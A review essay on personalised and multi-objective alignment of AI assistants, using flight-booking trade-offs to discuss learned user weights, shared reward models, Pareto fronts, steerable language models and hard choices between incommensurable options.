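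Kang (2026) proves a theorem based on this kind of intuition in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*. Its condition is that users' weights vary enough to cover every direction in the features that could change which option is best, though they needn't vary in ways that would never change a booking. If the condition holds, an assistant that repeatedly fits its model and favours what looks best has a bounded total loss, however long it runs. If it doesn't hold, then for any method in a broad class there are users for whom the expected total loss grows at least logarithmically with the number of rounds.

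The theorem assumes that the weighted-sum model is correct and that each user's best option beats the second-best by a minimum margin. Kang's simulation matched the prediction for a varied population, and the losses soon levelled off. But the simulation ran for 400,000 rounds with ten users, or about 40,000 choices each, far more than a traveller who books four flights a year could make in a lifetime.

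PReF, LoRe and VPL all need to know which answers came from the same person. In *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) tried to do without that information in simulated driving and robotics. Their method represents each recorded behaviour as a list of numbers, subtracts the rejected behaviour from the preferred one in every comparison, and finds the directions in which these differences vary most. A new user then answers some questions, and the method gives more weight to the directions that better predict the answers. This is consistent with Shirali and colleagues' proof that anonymous comparisons can't reveal the average reward, because the method takes only the directions from the crowd and gets the weights from the new user's answers.

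In the hardest task, a robot in a kitchen had to do whichever of four jobs its user wanted, such as moving a kettle. The anonymous method predicted 72% of users' choices, compared with 78% for a version that was given the identity of the user behind each answer and 52% for VPL. But when Kalra and colleagues trained the robot on the resulting rewards, it did the right job only 4.6% of the time with the anonymous method, compared with 66% for the version with identities. Predicting most choices correctly wasn't enough to produce the behaviour the user wanted. Each simulated user wanted just one job, so the experiment doesn't test how well the method learns a trade-off.

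### Tests against a shared model

The gains have been much smaller with real people than with simulated users, whom researchers designed to differ. PRISM, a common source of data, contains ratings of chatbot responses by 1,500 people in 75 countries. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared personal reward models with a shared one on PRISM and on a set of judgements about summaries of Reddit posts. The table gives the share of new users' choices that each model predicted.

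| | Reddit summaries | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Training users | 10 | 1,232 |
| Comparisons per training user | 2,097 | 22 |
| Shared model | 73.7% | 64.5% |
| PAL | 87.0% | 62.5% |
| LoRe | 82.6% | 56.5% |
| VPL | 68.7% | 60.3% |
| PReF (modified) | 65.3% | 62.7% |

PAL and LoRe clearly beat the shared model on the summaries, where users had simple, opposing preferences about style. No personal model beat the shared model on PRISM. Rezk and colleagues attribute earlier, more favourable results to missing comparisons with a shared model, inconsistent choices of data and released code that didn't reproduce the reported results.

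Eldagla and colleagues found an example of the first problem in LoRe's released code, which formatted rejected responses as lists, with brackets and quotation marks, and preferred responses as plain text. A model could identify the preferred response just by checking for brackets. When they corrected the formatting, accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the general-purpose reward model LoRe had started from.

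Scarce data per person is another possible explanation. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) reports that PRISM averages only six conversations per user, even after the least active participants are dropped. But Eldagla and colleagues also tested Community Alignment, using 200 people with a median of 225 comparisons each. Removing all personal deviations from their model changed its accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The deviations produced no gain even for people with more than 250 comparisons. For new users, predictions from personal weights fitted to five answers were about 1.2 points worse than those from the population's weights.

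A method that can't detect personal tastes would give the same result, so Eldagla and colleagues tested theirs by adding two opposing artificial tastes to the PRISM data. Accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, which shows that their model can find strong differences in this form. The researchers don't rule out weaker differences, or tastes that the underlying language model represents in some other way.

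People aren't fully consistent, so some of what personal models miss may be unpredictable, but that can't explain all of it. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), no reward model chose the response that fitted the user's preferences more than 76% of the time in any domain, although near-perfect accuracy was possible. Larger models weren't reliably better.

Rezk and colleagues also checked whether better predictions lead to better text. They had models write titles for researchers' abstracts and compared these with the researchers' own titles. Reward models whose accuracy differed by 20 points led to almost equally good titles. With a 7-billion-parameter model, putting relevant examples of the user's past preferences in the prompt worked better than any personal reward model. The weak link between prediction accuracy and text quality matters less for an assistant that ranks a list of flights,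 since it mainly has to predict the user's choice.

In the most direct test, people judged models trained on their own feedback. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) invited 530 PRISM participants back after two years to talk to four chatbots without knowing which was which. The first had learned from everyone's PRISM ratings. The second had too, but it also had a personal component, a weighted mix of shared elements much like PReF's but inside the language model. The third was the original model, and the fourth was a version with a description of the user in its prompt.

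| | Chosen first | Weekly price people would pay, relative to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Personal training | 31.8% | +$0.43 |
| Pooled training | 28.5% | +$0.33 |
| Original model | 22.0% | – |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7% | −$0.22 |

Most of the gain came from training on human feedback, rather than from personalising that training. Personal training added 1.46 points on a 100-point rating scale, a small but statistically significant difference. It also added ten cents a week to a hypothetical payment, but that difference was not quite significant. In Shenfeld and colleagues' best-known result, real users preferred PReF's responses to GPT-4o's default ones 67% of the time, but that comparison alone can't separate the benefit of personal weights from the benefit of learning what most people like.

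Kirk and colleagues think people may share many preferences about chatbots. For example, participants gave higher ratings to specific, concrete answers, and pooled training made answers more specific for everyone. The pooled model may also have adapted to individuals through their prompts, if they used the same topics and style as two years earlier. Both explanations fit chatbot responses better than flights. One answer can be more specific than another with no drawback for the user, but a traveller can't get flight C's duration at flight A's price.

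## The view that objectives should be kept separate and weighted by the user

Learning a person's weights from their choices takes many answers, and with real people it has done little better than a shared model. An assistant can instead let the user set the weights, keeping separate scores for price, duration, comfort and other goals and combining them only when there is a choice to make. The same person could then put price first for a holiday and speed first for a funeral, and the assistant wouldn't have to infer what had changed.

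Everyone who holds this view rejects using the same weights for all users, but they disagree about whether an assistant should score each option with a single number for a given user. If an assistant puts the user's own weights into a weighted sum, it still ranks flights, for example, by a single number. Some researchers object to the sum itself, because no choice of weights can express certain reasonable wishes.

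### Where weighted sums fail

An option is on the Pareto front if no other option is better on one objective without being worse on another. Flights A, B and C are all on the front, since each faster flight costs more. A flight that cost $450 and took 15 hours would not be, because B is both cheaper and faster. An assistant can discard such a flight without knowing anything about the user. To choose among the rest, it usually scalarises their scores.

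Suppose three holiday plans score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on savings and comfort. With a weight of w on savings and 1 − w on comfort, their weighted sums are

10w, 10(1 − w) and 4

Suppose an assistant scores three plans on two objectives as (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), and the user sets weights that add up to 1. The third plan's weighted sum is always 4, while at least one of the others has a sum of 5 or more. No choice of weights therefore selects (4, 4), even though it is the only acceptable plan for a user who needs at least 3 on each objective. Ranking the plans by the lower of their two scores does select (4, 4), because the lower scores are 0, 0 and 4.

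On a graph, (4, 4) lies below the straight line between the other two plans. A plan scoring (6, 6) would lie above the line and would win for any w between 0.4 and 0.6. The same problem can arise with flights. If the price of B rose from $420 to $600, B would still be on the front. But a traveller would have to value an hour at more than $50 to prefer B to A, and at less than about $33 to prefer B to C, so no value of time would make B the first choice. Someone who has $650 to spend and must arrive within 15 hours would still need B.

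Whether (4, 4) is the best plan can depend on how often the user travels. Alternating between the two extreme plans gives an average of 5 on each score, rather than 4. That suits someone who cares about their average over a year, but each trip would score 0 on something. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) examine this difference in general in *It's a matter of timescale*. With a weighted sum, it makes no difference whether one scores each step, each whole episode or the long-run average, but with other formulas each can lead to a different best policy. Their example is a work schedule for people who handle toxic substances, where a large dose in one day, the month's total and the long-run average can all do harm. They argue that existing methods deal with only one of these timescales at a time. A traveller who minds both a single exhausting trip and a tiring year has a milder version of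 the same problem.

### The dispute over scalar reward

Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains systems by trial and error, have argued about a broader version of this question. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward, a single number, or scalar, that the system receives at each step. A kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness, for example, would need perception to tell clean dishes from dirty ones and language to predict the next mess. According to the paper, a scalar reward can represent "weighted combinations of objectives" as well as attitudes to risk.

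*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) replied that weighted sums miss points where the Pareto front curves inwards, such as the point (4, 4), and that no scalar can represent a strict order of priority. It also argued that a single objective, rather than multiple objectives, is the special case, because a scalar is a list of rewards with one entry. A method that handles lists therefore also handles scalars, but the reverse isn't true.

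The (4, 4) example counts against weighted sums but not against all scalar objectives, because the lower of two scores is itself a single number. The two papers are also partly about different things. Silver and colleagues were explaining how intelligence might arise, and a system could become very capable by maximising a number that its user cares nothing about.

For a personal assistant, Vamplew and colleagues' practical arguments carry more weight. An assistant that stored only each flight's total cost, with time valued at $40 an hour, couldn't re-rank the flights for a user who is suddenly in a hurry, whereas one that stored prices and hours separately could do so immediately. The second assistant could also explain a booking by describing the trade-off it made and what a different trade-off would have led to. Vamplew and colleagues add that the people who specify an AI system's goals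 won't get them right the first time, and that priorities change, so someone has to be able to revise the goals.

Silver's later proposals also allow the reward to be revised. TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025) describes one such proposal, from Silver and Sutton's *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). A health assistant would combine a user's wish to stay fit with measurements such as vital signs into one reward, and adjust that reward as the user responds. It would still maximise one number at any moment, but the user's feedback would influence how that number is calculated.

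### Which goals a single number can express

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which goals fit a scalar reward that depends only on the latest step. A person's preferences between lotteries must meet five conditions:

- They can compare any two lotteries, even if only to say that they are indifferent.
- Their preferences don't run in circles.
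- Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportions, never changes which they prefer (independence).
- If they rank A above B and B above C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to them as B (continuity).
- Putting the same event before two possible futures can shrink the difference between them by some factor, but can't reverse it.

A single number can represent the balance between several objectives if the designer's preferences meet certain conditions, and having several objectives does not violate any of them. Bowling and colleagues discuss the example of an autonomous taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use.

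Limits on averages can break independence, the condition that mixing two options equally with a third should not change which one is preferred. Suppose a user wants the highest savings, provided that comfort averages at least 3. Writing each plan as (savings, comfort), they prefer (4, 4) to (10, 0), which is not comfortable enough. If each plan is mixed equally with (0, 10), the averages become (2, 7) and (5, 5). Both now meet the comfort limit, so the user prefers the second, which saves more. The user's best policy is to choose at random between (10, 0) and (0, 10), taking the first 70% of the time, for average savings of 7 and comfort of exactly 3. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) notes that with a scalar reward, by contrast, some deterministic policy is always at least as good as any random one.

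Strict priorities violate continuity. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) consider an outcome so bad that even the smallest chance of it is worse than any safe alternative. They prove that an agent then needs two numbers, the probability of staying safe and the expected reward, and should use the second only to break ties in the first. Few travellers are likely to want such a rule for ordinary bookings. Someone who gave strict priority to avoiding a missed connection would have to pay any price to cut the risk from 1.1% to 1.0%. A large but finite penalty describes most people's caution better, and a scalar reward can include it.

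*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proved that some tasks cannot be expressed as a reward that depends only on the current situation and action, and gave efficient algorithms for identifying those tasks. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that such a reward can reproduce a ranking of all policies under several objectives only if a weighted sum of those objectives also reproduces it. Apart from degenerate cases, such a reward therefore cannot express strict priorities among objectives, ranking by the lowest score, or counting how many targets a policy meets.

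The result is less restrictive than it sounds, because Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank every policy correctly, including bad ones. If the aim is only to make one fixed, non-random policy optimal, some reward always does so. Memory also helps. A user may care about the lower of their total savings and total comfort over a year, so whether the next trip should be cheap or comfortable depends on the earlier trips. A reward based only on the current booking can't take those into account, but an assistant that keeps running totals can score each booking by how much it raises the lower one. For a single purchase, one number per option is nearly always enough if it comes from the right formula.

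### Making language models adjustable

Ranking flights by a user's weights takes only a little arithmetic, but making a language model's advice or writing follow those weights is much harder. According to *One Model for All* (2026), ordinary training commits the model to "a *single*, developer-chosen average preference". To avoid this, developers can train a separate reward model for each objective, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, and train the language model on a weighted sum of their scores. The simplest version of this method requires a new training run for every set of weights.

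Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, reduced this to one run per objective. They trained copies of the same model on different rewards and then averaged the copies' parameters, the numbers that determine how a network behaves:

θ = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the parameters of the two copies, and λ is a setting between 0 and 1 that can change without more training. Averaging two networks normally produces one that performs badly, but it works here because both copies start from the same pretrained model and stay close to it. In news summarisation, with one reward for completeness and one for accuracy, the averaged models came close to the front that separate training runs produced. On Reddit posts they did slightly better. The method's guarantee covers only users whose own preferences are a weighted sum of the rewards used in training.

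Multi-Objective Direct Preference Optimization (MODPO), which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, reduces the computation needed for each training run. To balance helpfulness and harmlessness, a developer first trains a reward model for harmlessness. The language model then learns from comparisons of helpfulness, using its own probabilities to score each response on the weighted total of the two objectives. For each pair of responses, the method subtracts the harmlessness part of that total and divides by the weight on helpfulness. Training adjusts the model so that the remaining score predicts which response people found more helpful. In theory this produces the same models as reinforcement learning on the weighted sum, and it used about a third of the computation. It still produces a separate model for each set of weights.

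More recent methods put the weights in the prompt. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, trained a model called MAESTRO on requests that begin with instructions such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". They sampled the weights during training and kept shifting the sampling towards the weights on which the model performed worst, because no fixed way of sampling worked for every combination of objectives. Sampling mostly near equal weights was good enough for harmlessness against helpfulness, but for humour against helpfulness it left the model with almost no range of trade-offs.

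When asked which animals one can hunt for fun, MAESTRO listed some with all the weight on helpfulness, added advice about laws and licences with equal weights, and refused to answer with all the weight on harmlessness. The table compares MAESTRO with other methods by the weighted sum of their harmlessness and helpfulness rewards, where higher is better. Bone Soups averages models that were each trained on a blend of rewards, Rewards-in-Context puts target scores in the prompt, and Panacea builds the weights into the network.

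| | Training time (GPU hours) | Average score over 11 settings | Score at the worst setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 18.5 | 0.98 | 0.29 |
| Bone Soups | at least 18.8 | 1.12 | 0.41 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 20.1 | 0.83 | 0.02 |
| Panacea | 20.4 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| MAESTRO | 9.0 | 1.32 | 0.76 |

Training a separate model for each of the 11 settings took 102 GPU hours. When Lee and colleagues re-scored the responses with reward models not used in training, MAESTRO kept its lead, but Rewards-in-Context's scores collapsed, apparently because its model had overfitted to the reward models used in training.

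Writing the same percentages in a prompt for the untrained base model barely changed its responses, which had a range only a quarter to a fifth as wide as MAESTRO's. *MATO* (2026) likewise found that methods relying on prompts alone steered poorly, though they usually scored higher than trained methods, which steered smoothly. MATO's own method is designed to combine high scores with smooth steering by scoring each objective separately and adjusting its influence as the model writes. A user therefore can't assume that an ordinary chatbot will weigh price at 70% and comfort at 30% when told to. Lee and colleagues used Llama 2, a small model from 2023, so today's assistants may follow such instructions better. For bookings, an assistant could also avoid the problem by passing the weights to a program that calculates the weighted sum.

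### Sliders, limits and menus

The simplest control is a slider between two goals. If the slider has no units, the trade-off it sets can change even when the user doesn't move it. Suppose an assistant rescales price and duration so that each runs from 0 for the best flight on the list to 1 for the worst, and the user sets the slider in the middle. For flights A, B and C, prices span $400 and durations span nine hours, so an hour is worth about $44 at the middle setting and the assistant books B. The airline then adds a flight that costs $1,500 and takes 10 hours. Prices now span $1,200 and durations 10 hours, so an hour is worth $120 at the same setting. The assistant books C, and the user pays $280 more because of a flight they would never take. Marking the slider in dollars per hour avoids this problem. Percentages such as "80% harmless" have a similar problem, since their effect depends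 on the scales of the underlying scores.

Hard limits are easier to understand, and requiring at least 3 on each score finds the (4, 4) plan immediately. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) applies the idea to language models by maximising one objective while keeping the others above a chosen minimum. The drawback is that hard limits rule out options that miss by a little as well as those that miss by a lot. A traveller who sets a budget of $400 gets flight A and never sees flight B, which is $20 over the limit but saves six hours. If the traveller values an hour at $40, missing flight B is a net loss of $120. The assistant can prevent this by also showing the best option just outside each limit.

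A user who chooses from a menu of options on the Pareto front doesn't have to give any numbers. Three flights fit easily on a screen, but the front grows quickly as objectives are added. If 100 options differ at random on two unrelated objectives, about five of them will be on the front on average. With five objectives, about 44 will be. The assistant then has to choose which ones to show, so it makes some of the judgements that the menu was supposed to leave to the user. Trying evenly spaced weights and listing the winners tends to produce options bunched together, a long-known problem that Lee and colleagues mention. *SURF* (2026) adjusts the weights to cover the front more evenly. But a menu built from weighted sums will never include (4, 4), whatever the weights, so the assistant should pick from the whole front.

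### Who sets the weights and who lists the objectives

Critics object that people can't say what their weights are. This is a serious problem for a slider set in percentages, but less so for the other controls. A traveller choosing among the original three flights needs only a rough idea of what an hour is worth, and a menu doesn't require even that. People can also correct a setting after seeing what it leads to. Vamplew and colleagues propose a cycle in which the system works out the best policy for every possible trade-off, someone selects one, and they can switch to another without retraining the system if they dislike the result. This would work well for groceries, but somebody who flies four times a year would get little practice.

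The experiments on adjustable models don't answer this objection, because users didn't set the weights. Lee and colleagues stepped through 11 settings automatically, and reward models judged the responses. The results show that a model can follow weights, but not whether people can choose weights that serve them well. Many users will also never change the default weights, which will then act as a shared objective for them.

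Someone must also decide which objectives get a control and how to measure them. Sliders for price and duration don't help a traveller who cares about overnight flights. The labels can be misleading. In their experiments, Lee and colleagues measured humour with a classifier that gave higher scores to brief, casual replies than to long explanations, so a user who asked for more humour might mainly get shorter answers. Developers will also want to keep control of some objectives, and few would let a customer set harmlessness to zero.

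Vamplew and colleagues accept that adding an objective may mean changing the system itself, which is much more work than changing a weight. Prompts may make this easier. When Lee and colleagues trained a model on one pair of objectives and then named a different pair in the prompt, the model covered most of the new range of trade-offs. Helpfulness was in both pairs, though, so only one objective was new to the model. For bookings, the harder part is often getting the data, since an assistant can follow a request for quiet hotels only if it has some measure of noise.

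## The view that some trade-offs should go back to the user

On the fourth view, the assistant should rank options only as far as the user's preferences go and leave the remaining trade-offs to the user. Approaches that use shared defaults, learned weights or sliders all depend on some setting being right for the user, even if nobody has found it yet, and sometimes there may be no such setting. A traveller can know the price and duration of every flight, think it over, and still have no view on whether an hour is worth $15 or $30 to them. If the assistant picks a value in between and books accordingly, it settles a trade-off that the traveller hasn't settled.

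### The small-improvement argument

Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, gives the everyday example of choosing between a holiday in Lisbon, which is cheaper, and one in Barcelona, which has Gaudí's buildings. Suppose a traveller compares them as holidays, cost included, and finds neither better. If the two trips were equally good, taking $20 off the Lisbon trip would make it the better one. But many people would be as torn as before, so for them the trips can't have been equally good.

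This is the small-improvement argument, which Chang illustrates with lemon sorbet and apple pie in *Hard Choices* (2017). Wang calls two options incommensurable when neither is better and they aren't equal. Chang uses the word for things that share no unit of measurement, and choosing between such things can still be easy. For example, no unit measures both a slice of pie and a lifetime's achievement, but the achievement is clearly worth more. From here on, the word has Wang's meaning.

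Chang's own explanation of hard choices is parity, a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. Two options are on a par when they differ in value but the difference favours neither. The tart, refreshing sorbet and the warm, sweet pie differ in this way, though they are in the same neighbourhood of value overall. They are still comparable, since a thimbleful of sorbet is worse than a generous slice of pie. Similarly, few people torn between Lisbon and Barcelona would stay torn if Barcelona cost $5,000 more.

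### Indifference, ignorance and vagueness

An indifferent traveller is easy to serve. The assistant can book either trip, and a discount of one dollar settles the matter.

A choice between trips may be hard because the traveller doesn't know something that makes one of them a better fit, such as building work beside the Lisbon hotel. An assistant can look that up. Chang argues that ignorance can't explain every hard choice, because people are the authority on some of the relevant facts. Someone who has just tasted two desserts, for example, isn't missing information about which tastes better to them. This argument is weaker for holidays, because the traveller has to predict how much they will enjoy each city and may be wrong. Many hard bookings probably involve some ignorance as well.

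Vagueness is harder to separate from parity. "Better holiday" may be vague, as "tall" is, so that it is neither true nor false that Lisbon is better. Chang objects that people could then rationally settle hard choices arbitrarily, whereas tossing a coin between two careers seems wrong. Elson's *Heaps and Chains* (2014) uses vagueness against another of Chang's arguments, which moves from an easy comparison to a hard one through a chain of small changes. None of the changes seems big enough to make the options incomparable. Elson compares this to the old puzzle in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. The dispute has little practical effect for holidays, because a coin toss seems acceptable on either account. Wang thinks it is entirely appropriate there, but says Chang would still see something wrong with it.

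Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2020) argue in *The Case for Comparability* that things are always comparable and that denying this has absurd consequences. Risberg and Carlsson (2024), in *In defense of value incomparability*, answer one set of their arguments, which rests on the principle that anything good is better than anything that isn't. This debate is about which option is better, but an assistant also has to know which one its user prefers. Even if Lisbon is the better holiday, the traveller may not have formed a preference.

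Some evidence suggests that people's preferences have such gaps. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites two experimental papers on incomplete preferences. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) found incomplete preferences together with circular ones in data on choice under uncertainty. Neither shows how often gaps occur in ordinary shopping.

### A range of weights

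To represent such a gap, one can replace the single weight with a set of admissible weights, meaning all those the person could accept. One option then counts as at least as good as another only if it is so under every weight in the set. For a traveller whose value of time lies anywhere from $15 to $30 an hour, the full costs of the three flights at the two ends are:

| | Flight A | Flight B | Flight C |
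|---|---|---|---|
| $15 an hour | $600 | $630 | $865 |
| $30 an hour | $900 | $840 | $1,030 |

C is the worst flight at both ends of the range for the value of time. Each flight's full cost rises in a straight line with that value, so C is also the worst everywhere in between. A is the best at the low end and B at the high end. The assistant should therefore discard C and return A and B, even though all three are on the Pareto front.

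The model also passes the small-improvement test. If A becomes $10 cheaper, B is still better by $50 at the high end of the range, so the traveller remains undecided. A would have to be $60 cheaper, or B $30 cheaper, to be at least as good as the other across the whole range. For someone whose hour is worth exactly $20, a discount of one dollar on either would be enough to decide the choice.

The assistant should compare the flights under the same weight each time. If it gave each flight its own range of costs, A would cost $600 to $900 and the discounted A $590 to $890. Those ranges overlap, so they wouldn't even show that the same flight is better when it costs less. In *Parity, interval value, and choice*, Chang argues that no representation of value by intervals is compatible with parity. A set of weights avoids the problem with the discount, but it may not capture everything Chang means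 by parity.

With three or more options, an assistant could drop every option that isn't best under at least one admissible weight, or drop only those that a single rival beats under every admissible weight. The first rule would drop the holiday plan that scored (4, 4) on savings and comfort, while the second would keep it, because each extreme plan beats it under only some weights. The second rule is safer for an assistant that returns options, since the user may want something that a weighted sum can't express.

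The same range can also describe an assistant's uncertainty about a value the user does have. If every value from $15 to $30 is equally likely, B is $15 better than A on average, and an assistant that can't ask should book B. But when the user has no settled value, that $15 is an average over rates the user has never chosen between.

### Whether an assistant can recognise a hard choice

Wang argues that current AI agents face an Identification Problem. Because they are optimisers, they can't tell incommensurable options from equal ones, or from pairs where the user has a clear preference. A weighted sum always produces a winner or an exact tie. A Pareto method keeps both A and C on the list even for the $10 user, who plainly prefers A. Measuring how evenly an agent's probabilities are spread over its possible actions doesn't help either, because an even spread can also come from equality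 or missing information.

According to Wang, this causes three problems. Developers can't give an agent a value system that treats some choices as hard. People may reasonably distrust an agent that never treats a choice as hard. Records of choices can't reveal a person's values when the person had no preference between the options.

The argument fits route planners better than chatbots, which can say that a choice is hard and explain why. Wang replies that a language model doing this is only predicting text, and that no study has shown that such models can tell incommensurability from equality or uncertainty. A traveller needn't care how the assistant does it as long as it hands back the right choices, but it may not. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Xiyuan Wang (2026) tested leading models on problems where preferences were incomplete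 or no valid solution existed, and found that the models systematically failed to distinguish these from problems with a definite answer. The tasks came from social choice, which combines the preferences of several people, so the results are only indirect evidence about serving one undecided user.

As a remedy, Wang proposes an ensemble, a group of reward models with slightly different weights, each representing one acceptable trade-off. If the same option scores highest in every model, the agent has a preference. If the options tie in every model, it is indifferent, and if the models rank them differently, the choice is hard. For the flights, two models are enough, one at $15 an hour and one at $30. C is not the best option in either model, while A is best in one and B in the other.

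Wang presents the ensemble as a concept and doesn't test it. It is hard to decide which weights to admit. With a range of $21 to $30, the ensemble would book B, and with $10 to $120 it would return all three flights, so whoever sets the range also determines how much choice the user gets. The ends of the range are also hard to justify, since someone who accepts $15 will rarely have a reason to rule out $14. Developers could train the models on the user's past choices, but the models' outputs would then tend to differ most for users with little data. Those differences would reflect ignorance, which Wang wants to keep separate from incommensurability.

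In *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, Villiger (2026) suggests using the structure of a choice to flag possible parity. The signs are that the values differ in kind, neither dominates, and the data fit several explanations equally well. Almost every flight search involves both money and time, which differ in kind, so a booking assistant would have to rely mostly on the third sign.

### Helping the user decide

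Wang's second difficulty, the Resolution Problem, would remain even if an assistant recognised every hard choice. For Wang, resolving a hard choice means coming to prefer one option through deliberation, not just picking one. People can do this by reconsidering what they want. Wang argues that no known AI system can revise its own objectives in a comparable way, and that building one that could might be dangerous. Without this ability, an assistant can refer the choice to a person or pick at random. Solving the Resolution Problem would achieve little for a personal assistant, because if it revised its own objective to favour Lisbon, the traveller would still have no preference.

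Chang thinks people can respond to a hard choice by committing or by drifting. A traveller commits by putting themselves behind some feature of an option, such as Barcelona's architecture, which gives them a new reason to choose it. A traveller who drifts takes an option without committing to it, perhaps the easiest to book. Villiger describes how an assistant can help with either. A conversation may prompt the user to find a reason of their own, or the user may recognise one in the assistant's text and adopt it. Accepting the assistant's verdict wouldn't by itself count as committing. If the user is content to drift, the assistant can pick an option for them, as a coin toss would.

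Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reach a similar position by criticising the idea that an AI system should simply satisfy preferences. They argue that if a system treats a gap in someone's preferences as a ranking, it may reliably steer that person towards outcomes they haven't yet formed a preference about. In their view, a good assistant helps the user make an informed choice and stays neutral about which option is best, and developers should train assistants to meet the standards of that role. Wang objects that such standards can conflict in incommensurable ways. Sparing the user effort, for example, could conflict in this way with leaving the decision to them.

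But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that a single score can be appropriate in narrow contexts such as travel planning and grocery shopping, where people often know how to weigh time, cost and comfort. Their example of a gap is whether to leave a democracy, where one is at severe risk of poverty, for a secure life without political freedom. Their argument supports handing that decision back to the user much more strongly than it supports handing back a choice of flights.

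### The reply that people choose anyway

A traveller who can't rank A and B will still buy one of them. If they buy B, their choice seems to imply that an hour is worth at least $20 to them.

But as Wang points out, the traveller may have preferred B all along, picked it arbitrarily, or come to prefer it while deciding. One purchase can't distinguish these possibilities, but several can reveal more. A traveller with a settled rate should switch flights near a fixed price, whereas an undecided one may buy A one month and B the next, and keep alternating after A becomes $10 cheaper. In a logit model, the undecided traveller's choices would look random, like the pooled choices of the three users, even though the traveller would never buy C.

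In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove that a person who has to choose between incomparable options will look less than fully rational to an assistant that learns from those choices. In an assistance game, that can weaken the assistant's reason to defer to them. Forced choices could therefore make the assistant less likely to consult the user about the trade-offs that, on this view, should go back to the user. Benavoli and colleagues note that developers usually collect preference data without allowing the answer "I can't compare these". Wang doubts that most people could tell that answer apart from indifference or uncertainty. An assistant could instead test for indifference by offering a small discount on one option and seeing whether it settles the choice, so the user wouldn't need to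 know any of these terms.

The reply is right that each booking implies a bound on the rate, and an assistant can use that bound to predict the next booking. If the traveller has committed to saving time, the rate is now theirs, but the booking doesn't show that they had it beforehand.

A related reply is that people ought to have complete preferences, because gaps in their preferences let others exploit them. Suppose changing flights is free and a traveller holds a ticket for A that cost $290. They swap it for B, which they don't consider worse, and later swap B for A at $300. They now have the original flight and $10 less. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer, citing work by Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen, that the traveller can avoid the loss by never accepting an option worse than one they have already turned down. An assistant can easily keep a record of the rejected options.

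### The reply that it defeats delegation

In a 2024 essay that Wang quotes, Chang wrote that in hard choices "a machine should halt its processing and await human input". Wang objects that this often defeats the purpose of delegating. A self-driving car that handed every hard choice to its driver would be useless and dangerous. The objection is weaker for flight booking, and Wang recommends paying most attention to hard choices where agents decide rarely and slowly. But one trip can involve choosing a flight, a seat, a hotel, a transfer and insurance, and a user who has to make all five choices has delegated little more than the search.

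The range limits how often this happens. For the traveller with a range of $15 to $30 an hour, a six-hour saving is a hard choice only if it costs between $90 and $180. The range also limits the cost of a wrong pick. Booking B leaves this traveller at most $30 worse off at any rate they could accept, and many people would rather have the assistant book B and tell them than interrupt them to ask. The stakes are higher for an apartment that saves 20 hours of commuting a month and costs $450 a month more. Either choice could leave the user up to $150 a month worse off, or $1,800 over a year's lease, which makes the decision worth handing back to them.

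Users can also delegate close calls, for example by telling the assistant to book the cheaper flight whenever it can't rank two. If it can't rank them when the faster flight costs between $15 and $30 more per hour saved, this rule makes it book as if the user's time were worth $15 an hour. The opposite rule would make it book as if an hour were worth $30. If the developer sets the rule without telling anyone, the user again has an exchange rate between time and money that they never chose.

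## How much people differ, and which differences deserve deference

An assistant's choice among the four views matters more when its users differ more in their preferences. If they all valued time similarly enough for flight B to suit everyone, the assistant would not need to learn or ask about each person's rate. These differences are hard to measure because real options usually differ in many ways at once. Taxi apps offer some of the cleanest evidence, since the same person repeatedly chooses between a lower fare and a shorter wait.

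### Taxi bids in Prague

Liftago, a taxi app in Prague, asks several nearby drivers to bid for each ride. The rider sees each bid's price, waiting time, car model and driver rating, then picks a bid or declines them all. *Personalized Pricing and the Value of Time* (Buchholz, Doval and colleagues, 2025) studied 1.9 million of these requests and 5.2 million bids from 2016 to 2018. In 58–70% of auctions, depending on the time of day, riders could wait less by paying more. When they faced that trade-off, they took the lowest price two to three times as often as the shortest wait.

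The researchers estimated each rider's value of time with a logit model. Drivers can ask for a higher price when demand is unusually high, for example after a big match, and riders who pay it may simply have no alternative. A naive model would make these riders look indifferent to price. To correct for this, the researchers relied on differences in how high drivers habitually bid, since which drivers are nearby is largely chance.

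A single choice can't show whether someone who paid $2 to save eight minutes is an impatient person or was late for a train. Repeated choices can help, because the person stays the same while the situation changes. The 113,916 riders in the data made about 17 requests each on average. Buchholz and colleagues split a rider's weight on waiting into four parts:

weight on a minute = rider + pick-up area + drop-off area + time of day

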